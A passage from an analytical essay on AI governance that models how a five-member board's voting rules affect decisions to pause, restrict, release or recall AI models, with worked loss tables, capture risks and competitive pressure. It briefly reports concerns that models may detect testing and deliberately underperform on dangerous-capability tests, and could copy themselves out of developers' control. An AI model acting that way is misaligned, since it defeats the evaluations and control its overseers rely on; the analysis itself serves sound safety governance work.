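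Choosing board members for their knowledge of catastrophic risks would probably produce a more cautious board. But if pausing an AI system requires unanimity, one member who is confident that the system is safe can block the pause, however cautious the others are. A government or company that wanted to prevent a pause would therefore need to choose only one member carefully.

### Pausing, restricting and releasing

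So far, the board of five could only leave its system running or pause it. It might also restrict the system, for example by limiting who can use it or cutting its access to the internet. Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 2 units and halves the chance of harm. A member who puts the probability of harm at p then expects to lose 2 + 50p with a restriction, 100p with an unrestricted system and 8 with a pause.

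| Member's estimate | Leave running | Restrict | Pause | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 8 | Leave running |
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | 8 | Restrict |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 8 | Restrict |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 8 | Pause |
| 40% | 40 | 22 | 8 | Pause |

Restricting the system is better than leaving it alone when p is above 4%, and pausing it is better than restricting it when p is above 12%. Four members therefore prefer restricting the system to leaving it alone, and three prefer restricting it to pausing it. Under simple majority, restricting it wins a direct vote against either alternative.

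Suppose the same board must now decide whether to release a new model that it has so far withheld. Each member's estimates for this model are the same as before, and withholding it causes a loss of 8, as a pause does. The board can release the model freely or with the same restriction.

| Proposal | Members in favour | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the running system | 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
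| Restrict the running system | 4 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Release the new model without restrictions | 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Release the new model with the restriction | 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Under unanimity, the existing system keeps running without restrictions and the new model stays unreleased, even though each member considers the two equally dangerous. The member who puts the risk at 2% votes against restricting the existing system, and the member who puts it at 40% votes against releasing the new one. Under a four-of-five rule, the board restricts the existing system but withholds the new one. Only a simple majority can treat both the same way, allowing each to be used with restrictions, if the board votes on the restriction in each case.

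When board members estimate the losses from a pause and the probability of harm, they can reasonably take into account that people already depend on the existing system and that it has a record of safe use. If the board also uses these facts to justify a higher threshold for pausing the system, it counts them twice.

A restriction that halved the harm while sacrificing less than 1 unit could pass even under unanimity, because the break-even would be below 2% and all five members would agree. A board with a high threshold can therefore gain more from developing safeguards that sacrifice little than from repeating a vote on a pause. It should also choose carefully which proposal to put first, because the 10% member votes for a pause if it is the only proposal but prefers the restriction once that is available.

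### Letting one member recall a model

The 40% member might accept the new model if she could withdraw it at the first sign of danger. Similarly, the pessimistic investor agreed to buy when he was given control over selling. But the investors received the same sum whenever they sold, while a board may recall an AI model too late to prevent harm.

Suppose that if the new model is harmful, warning signs appear in time with probability r. Someone then recalls it, at a cost of 8, and prevents the harm. Otherwise the full loss of 100 occurs. A member who thinks the model is harmful with probability p expects a release to cost

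p × [8r + 100(1 − r)] = p × (100 − 92r).

She votes for an unrestricted release if this is less than 8, the cost of withholding the model. A higher threshold for release requires a more worried member's vote, and so more confidence in the warning signs:

| Votes needed to release | Estimate of the pivotal member | Warning signs must come in time in at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10% | 22% of harmful cases |
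| 4 of 5 | 20% | 65% of harmful cases |
| 5 of 5 | 40% | 87% of harmful cases |

Timely warnings may be that common for some harms, such as bad advice that users report, but they may not be for the worst harms. Scher and colleagues note that once a company has published a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work), it is not feasible to stop people from using the model. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could copy itself out of its developers' control before its training was finished. A right of recall does little against either danger. It is most useful for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers and has gone through stages of limited use.

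The recall also has to happen when the warning comes. If a recall needed all five votes, the warning would have to multiply the odds of harm by more than 4.3 to persuade the member who puts the probability of harm at 2%. If it needed four votes, a factor of about 1.7 would be enough. Letting any one member recall the model removes this obstacle.

However, an unconditional right of recall can give a single member a veto over release. Suppose the board releases models by simple majority, and warning signs come in time in 30% of harmful cases. The 2%, 5% and 10% members vote for release, and the 40% member recalls the model the next day because she still thinks it is too dangerous. A one-member recall suits a board that releases models only by unanimity, since every member has already agreed that the model is worth trying. A board that releases models by simple majority could require evidence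 of a new danger before one member can recall a model, and let a majority decide whether the recall should last.

### Giving one person the power to stop a system

Making a stop easier to call leads to more false alarms, but the harm they do depends on how long each stop lasts. Suppose a one-day halt does 0.1 units of harm and might prevent 100. It is worth calling if the chance of preventing that harm is more than one in a thousand. If a project has 200 technical staff and each has a 2% chance of calling a needless halt in any year, there will be about four such halts a year, doing 0.4 units of harm in total. If each one became a full pause that did 8 units of harm, the total would be 32.

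This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's combination of instant halts and senior approval for longer ones. The argument is strongest when the person calling the halt has private information and can use the time to share it. The board of five has no private information to share, so a day's halt would probably leave its estimates and votes unchanged. Letting one person call a halt therefore makes more sense for the staff who watch a system than for a board whose members simply hold different beliefs.

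A member who could repeat a short halt every day could in effect impose a permanent pause. To prevent this, a board could allow each member only a few halts a year or require new evidence for each one. Scher and colleagues set a similar limit on surprise inspections, capping them at 20 a year in any one country.

The power to stop a project also attracts people who want to misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety. She suggests instead letting staff request a halt, with a risk team quickly reviewing the request, but she doubts that this would be fast enough in the most urgent cases. A member could also threaten to stop the project unless colleagues conceded on another issue. That threat is much weaker if a halt lasts a day than if it lasts until the member agrees to end it.

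Outsiders might try to *capture* a member, for example by bribery or political pressure. If each of five members has an independent 5% chance of capture, at least one is captured 23% of the time, and two or more about 2% of the time. Requiring two members rather than one to impose a long pause would therefore make it about ten times less likely that captured members could do so alone. The same 23% risk applies to a unanimity rule for pausing, because a company that wanted to keep its system running would need to influence only one member to block a pause.

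Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that universities, funders and other institutions should be able to veto military or abusive uses of AI research, because ethics reviews without that power leave nobody responsible for stopping such uses. A group would decide on each veto, only in specified circumstances such as a violation of international law, and those affected could appeal. These conditions would limit the damage from capture and false alarms.

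Sahoo and colleagues' numerical model gives little support to their proposal for a veto. They calculate that a chain of six organisations has about a 13% chance of effective enforcement without a veto, but they assume that enforcement always works with one. They acknowledge elsewhere that hostile actors could capture a veto, but the model leaves out both this risk and the risk of mistaken vetoes. The general argument for giving someone clear authority to refuse is stronger than these figures.

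### Requiring unanimity before a release

The usual argument for unanimous approval is that a bad release could do permanent damage, while the board can always approve a good model later. The error-cost formula from the third section gives how much worse a harmful release must be than a wrongly withheld model to justify unanimity. Withholding a safe model causes a loss of 8, and releasing a harmful one causes a loss 92 greater than withholding it, so the ratio is 11.5. For five members who are each right 80% of the time, with even initial odds, the best rule requires four votes for release.

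Unanimity becomes the best rule when the harm reaches 520 units, or 65 times the loss from withholding the model. If the harm is more than 1,025 times that loss, even five votes in favour are too little evidence to justify a release. For people who think a model might cause human extinction, this result supports Hastings-Woodhouse's position that a project should stop if nobody can make a sound safety case.

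These figures come from a model of juries with independent evidence. An AI board's evidence would be less independent, since its members might all rely on the same tests. Hastings-Woodhouse describes evidence that some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, and warns that they might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A higher threshold would not help if all five members trusted the same misleading result, or if they agreed for incompatible reasons, as in the earlier release vote. Having separate teams run different tests would probably protect a board better than requiring one more vote.

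Unanimity also has a drawback when the most worried member is wrong. If the true probability of harm from the new model is 2%, withholding it loses 8 units to avoid an expected loss of 2. A board that does this repeatedly could delay useful medicines or better defences against cyberattacks. The member who blocks each release may also gain influence over matters unrelated to safety, such as which companies get access first.

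Withholding a model prevents less harm when a competitor might release a similar one. Suppose that if the board withholds its model, there is a 50% chance that a competitor will soon release one that causes the same harm. Withholding then prevents half of the expected harm, and the break-even for release rises from 8% to 16%. Three members now favour an unrestricted release. If withholding prevents a quarter of the expected harm, four members favour release, and if it prevents less than a fifth, all five do.

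The board could then vote unanimously to release the model even though no member thought it less dangerous than before. If several companies' boards reasoned this way, each could meet its own strict voting rule and release its model, even though every board would have preferred that they all withhold theirs.
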